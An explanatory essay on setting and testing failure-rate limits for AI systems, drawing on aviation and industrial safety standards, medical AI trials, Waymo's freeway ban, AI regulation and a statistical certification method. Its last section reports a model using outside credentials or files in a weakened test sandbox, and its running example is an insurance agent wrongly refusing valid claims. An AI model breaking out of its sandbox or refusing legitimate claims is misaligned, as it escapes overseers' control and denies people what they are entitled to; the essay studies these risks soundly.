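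The calculation alone isn't enough for approval. No single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, and a design that meets the 10^-9 limit can still fall short if experience indicates that such a failure can happen. The FAA also accepts results up to about three times the limit because the inputs are uncertain. The numbers are only for hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and the FAA doesn't regard them as accident-rate goals.

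This calculation assigns no failure rate to software, because software doesn't wear out like a pump and a complex program has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA instead accepts what it calls development assurance, in which the manufacturer writes down what the software must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The process must be stricter when a malfunction could have worse consequences. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C, the industry's software standard, that meeting one of its levels does not imply any particular failure rate.

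A developer can't easily apply this process to an agent that runs on a language model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that the process relies on reading the code and tracing what each part does, whereas a neural network's behaviour is spread over millions or billions of learned numbers. If the claims agent refuses a valid claim, an inspector can't trace the refusal to a line of code.

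Levy and Perl also write that no commercial air crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the DO-178 standards. Their source is from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. That software did what its designers had specified. Checking a program against its requirements can't reveal that the requirements are dangerous. Similarly, if an insurer wrote a bad refusal policy, checking that an agent followed it perfectly wouldn't reveal the problem.

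### Safety levels per use and per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe. It assigns each safety function, such as closing a valve when a tank overheats, one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two ranges of permitted failure rates, one for functions that are needed only occasionally and one for functions that are needed often or run continuously.

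| Level | On demand: failures per use | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Uses without failure, 95% confidence | Hours without failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 300,000 | 3 billion |

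The last two columns come from an annex to the standard, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce. They use the strict end of each range. (Daniels and Tudor's copy misprints the figure for continuous SIL 1 at 99% confidence as 460,000 hours instead of 4.6 million.) *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the loose end, so its counts are ten times smaller.

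Secondary accounts sometimes mix up the two ranges, which differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A valve that has to close once a year and fails one time in 10,000 has about the same hourly failure rate as a continuous function that fails once in 100 million hours.

The hourly range applies to the claims agent because it decides 1,000 claims a day and is therefore in constant use. At a 4% error rate, it makes about 1.7 errors an hour, or about 170,000 times the SIL 1 limit. If only serious errors count, the insurer tolerates one every ten years, or 1.1 × 10^-5 per hour, which is slightly above the SIL 1 limit. Using the on-demand column instead would make this unsuitable system look certified, because the upper bound on its error rate, 8.9%, is just inside that column's range for SIL 1.

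IEC 61508 is also less strict about software than its failure rates might suggest. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that each rate applies to a whole safety function, including its hardware. The software inherits the function's level, but the standard only recommends development methods and doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets the rate. Ladkin and Littlewood believe that companies should routinely demonstrate this, but know of very few that have.

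Daniels and Tudor object that such demonstrations usually rest on a false assumption, that the program is equally likely to succeed every time it runs. Suppose a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. It runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Just before that failure, the usual calculation would give 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in about 11,700 hours.

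The two sides partly agree. Ladkin and Littlewood also reject just plugging in the hours, and they require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe software that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had assured them that it didn't depend on GPS signals at all. A claims agent could have a similar hidden dependence, such as on a price database that was always available during the test. Random sampling protects the insurer against an unrepresentative choice of claims, but not against a later change in a condition that all the tested claims shared.

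### Medical limits depend on the alternative

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration for the first time authorised an AI system, IDx-DR, to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking it. The system examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can cause blindness. Ordinary clinic staff can take the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

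The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with more than mild disease that the system detects, and specificity, the share of the others that it correctly clears. The developer discussed the targets with the FDA in advance.

| | Target | Result | 95% interval | Value the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

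Both results beat their targets, but the trial formally tested them against the lower values in the last column. It showed with high confidence that the sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%, because the interval starts at 81.8%. The system found 173 of the 198 people with the disease, and it would have had to find about 179 to show that sensitivity was above 85% with the same confidence. The insurer has the same problem when its agent gets 96 of 100 claims right but the lower bound is only 91%.

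A system that misses one patient in eight would be unacceptable in an aircraft, but it can still help in screening for diabetic eye disease, because fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same reference standard. The cases the system missed were also mostly less urgent, and it detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

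Abràmoff and colleagues took several precautions that an insurer could copy. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the developer from accessing it or the results. The specialists who graded the reference photographs didn't know the system's answers. Forty patients lacked a reference grade, so the researchers also calculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above 75%. However, the developer paid for the trial.

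The FDA placed the device in class II, its middle risk category, and made clinical performance testing one of the conditions. But a trial's results apply only to the procedure it tested. In the trial, staff could retake poor photographs and use drops to widen pupils, and the system gave a result for 96.1% of patients. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at a German diabetes hospital, where staff used no drops and took no new photographs once the system had rejected a set. There, the system gave a result for only 63.4% of 875 patients.

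Patients without a result were about 15 years older on average, and many had cataracts or small pupils. In act-or-defer terms, the system deferred far more often, and its deferrals fell on these groups. When it gave a grade, it matched the eye doctor's four-level grade in 54.2% of cases, overstated the severity in 41.0% and understated it in 4.8%. These figures aren't comparable with the trial's sensitivity, because choosing among four grades is harder than separating mild from more serious disease.

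Regulators and researchers can also compare a system with current practice instead of setting a fixed accuracy target. For *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

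The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. They are a good measure of harm because many are cancers that the screening missed. The protocol allowed the rate to be at most 20% higher with AI. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly ruled out a 20% increase but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

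This design tests the whole process, including what radiologists do with the AI's suggestions. The insurer could likewise assign claims at random to its adjusters or to the agent with its safeguards. If adjusters err on 2% of claims, a 20% margin allows the agent to err on up to 2.4%. If the agent is exactly as good as the adjusters, the insurer needs about 19,000 claims in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the agent stays within the margin. With this comparison, the insurer doesn't have to choose an absolute error rate, but it accepts whatever harm the adjusters cause now.

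### A good average didn't keep Waymo on the freeway

In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Road traffic in the US killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Some comparisons need hundreds of billions of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

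Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since collected that kind of mileage by carrying passengers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) adds that Waymo found 95% fewer serious crashes. Both figures are the company's own calculations, and the one for injury crashes is stronger because those crashes are common enough to count. The total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's calculation requires every mile to be free of deaths and uses an average for all US roads instead of the places where Waymo drives.

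On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued rides on city streets.

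Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, so the incident didn't affect the injury statistics. Even if a dozen such incidents had each injured someone, they would have added only one injury crash per 22 million miles. For a road worker, the relevant rate is how often a car that reaches a closed lane drives into it. This is a conditional failure rate, which an average over all miles doesn't show. The three cars that entered the same closure also shared the same software, so their mistakes weren't independent.

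The department had reason to doubt that the problem was rare in those conditions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June after similar incidents, and that the department considered the earlier corrections insufficient. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres, including some at road closures. Waymo called the cases it addressed largely isolated. A list of incidents can reveal a kind of failure that an average hides, though it can't establish a failure rate without the number of journeys.

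To lift the ban, Waymo must show it has taken effective corrective action, but the published conditions include no failure rate. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco accepts that driverless cars are safer than human drivers but says they often fail to understand context. An insurance regulator could act on the same grounds against an agent that kept refusing valid claims after house fires, and a better overall record than the adjusters' would be a poor defence.

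### Laws that ask for accuracy without a number

The EU AI Act places its main reliability duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no minimum. The developer has to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires a process for managing risks and reducing what remains to an acceptable level, but it doesn't give a number for that level. According to Levy and Perl, neither article specifies what form the evidence has to take.

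In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, but the proposal wouldn't introduce a maximum error rate. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention home insurance claims, so the agent in the example might not have to meet Article 15.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and organisations using it are meant to define how much risk they tolerate. Pan and colleagues describe a newer NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, in which evaluators state what they want to know, build tests for the particular use, take measurements, and then question what the results mean. The draft would help the insurer design a better test, but it wouldn't determine whether an error rate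 of 4% is acceptable.

A general law could hardly set one numerical limit for everything it covers, because a limit suited to a hiring tool would make no sense for a surgical robot. But a developer who chooses both the accuracy level and how to measure it can comply with a very weak claim, and people affected by the system may have no say in either choice.

### A regulator sets the rate and a test checks it

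Levy and Perl propose to fill this gap in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Then the developer must use a statistical test to show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is below that limit. They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. No major jurisdiction has yet set such a limit for AI.

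For the second stage they recommend RoMA, which needs only a system's outputs and confidence scores. For example, RoMA might start with a photograph in which a car's camera system correctly detects a pedestrian. It makes many copies with small random changes, such as added noise, and records the highest score the system gives to any wrong answer on each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, it transforms them mathematically and checks again.

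The probability that a random change causes a failure is then

P = 1 − Φ((t − m) / s),

where m and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores, t is the score at which the wrong answer counts as a failure, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. If t lies six standard deviations above the average, P is about one in a billion. A second method, gRoMA, averages such results over many photographs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for chance in which ones the tester picked.

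RoMA derives a tiny probability from a small sample by fitting a bell curve to the scores, and this is also the method's weakest point. Suppose one random change in 10,000 makes the system behave completely differently. A sample of 1,000 copies would miss this 90% of the time, and the remaining scores could still fit a bell curve. RoMA would then report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is one in 10,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

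RoMA's estimates have been accurate in the tests that Levy and Perl cite, at least for failures that aren't rare. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates differed from exact calculations by less than one percentage point and took minutes instead of hours. When language models were given text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality, yet two estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the true values of about 94%. An error of 0.2 points is harmless when the limit is 5%, but it is 2 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

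If the scores aren't normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until they are, and stating which inputs the certificate leaves out. This weakens the first stage, because the range is supposed to reflect what the system will face in use. RoMA also starts only from inputs that the system classifies correctly. If the system misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the calculation excludes that case, so the result measures stability under small changes rather than overall accuracy.

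The method deliberately excludes attacks and, like aviation's calculations, covers only failures that happen by chance. For the insurer, it could cover blurred photographs and typing mistakes but not forged receipts.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic emergency brake. They adopt aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per hour and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The condition is

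Σ wᵢ · P(failure in condition i) ≤ 10^-9,

where wᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. The authority can then give each condition its own share of the limit, much as the British regulators did for Concorde.

The case study reports no measurements, so it shows how a certificate would be structured but not that a braking system could qualify for one. With Hoeffding's inequality, confirming a failure rate of 10^-9 with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 independent samples, or 73,000 years at a million samples per second. The exact binomial bound would need 4.6 billion samples without a failure. The units also differ, because RoMA estimates failures per altered image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour.

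The first stage is still useful without RoMA. An authority could define which claims are urgent and decide that an insurer may wrongly refuse at most one in 100 of them. The insurer would have to show 299 randomly chosen urgent claims without a wrongful refusal, which gives 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Anyone could repeat that test after an update, and the public could debate whether one in 100 is acceptable.

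### Should the largest risks have a number?

Developers of the most capable models also have to judge the risk of rare and very serious harm. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low. It also reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These percentages help compare models, but they don't give the probability of serious harm in real use, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of that use.

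OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, introduces safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their templates for autonomous systems with machine learning, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) build it from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it down until evidence can support or refute each part.

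The developer also has to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The insurer might claim that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than one in 100 urgent insurance claims, and cite a test of 299 of them as evidence. A wrongful refusal found after launch would count directly against the agent's record. Evidence that the adjuster overlooks certain errors would undermine the test without showing that the agent is unsafe, and the insurer would then need new evidence, such as a second adjuster's marks. A certificate is only one piece of evidence in such a case, and the developer still has to show that its assumptions hold.

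A safety case can state its conclusion as a number or a word. Bloomfield and colleagues note that combining doubts into an overall level of confidence is still a research problem, and that in many situations the result is a judgement such as "adequate". Such words are ambiguous, since one reader may take "low" to mean 1% a year and another one in a million, a 10,000-fold difference. Levy and Perl argue that publishing a number lets others challenge the value judgement behind it and gives later tests something to confirm or contradict.

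The case against numerical thresholds is strongest for harms that have never happened. British regulators could start from a record of air accidents, but no comparable record exists for AI systems escaping their developers' control. Tests can't confirm very low probabilities either, and any estimate has to include the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. A developer under pressure to release a model could also adjust uncertain assumptions until the estimated risk falls below the threshold.

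A failure rate can be a useful design target even when nobody can verify it. In aviation, the 10^-9 limit leads engineers to add independent backups, and separate rules prohibit single points of failure regardless of the calculated failure rate. An AI developer could similarly design a system so that a model can cause severe harm only if several safeguards fail, and measure how often each one fails. Since safeguards can miss the same dangerous actions, the developer would also have to test them together on actions designed to get past all of them.
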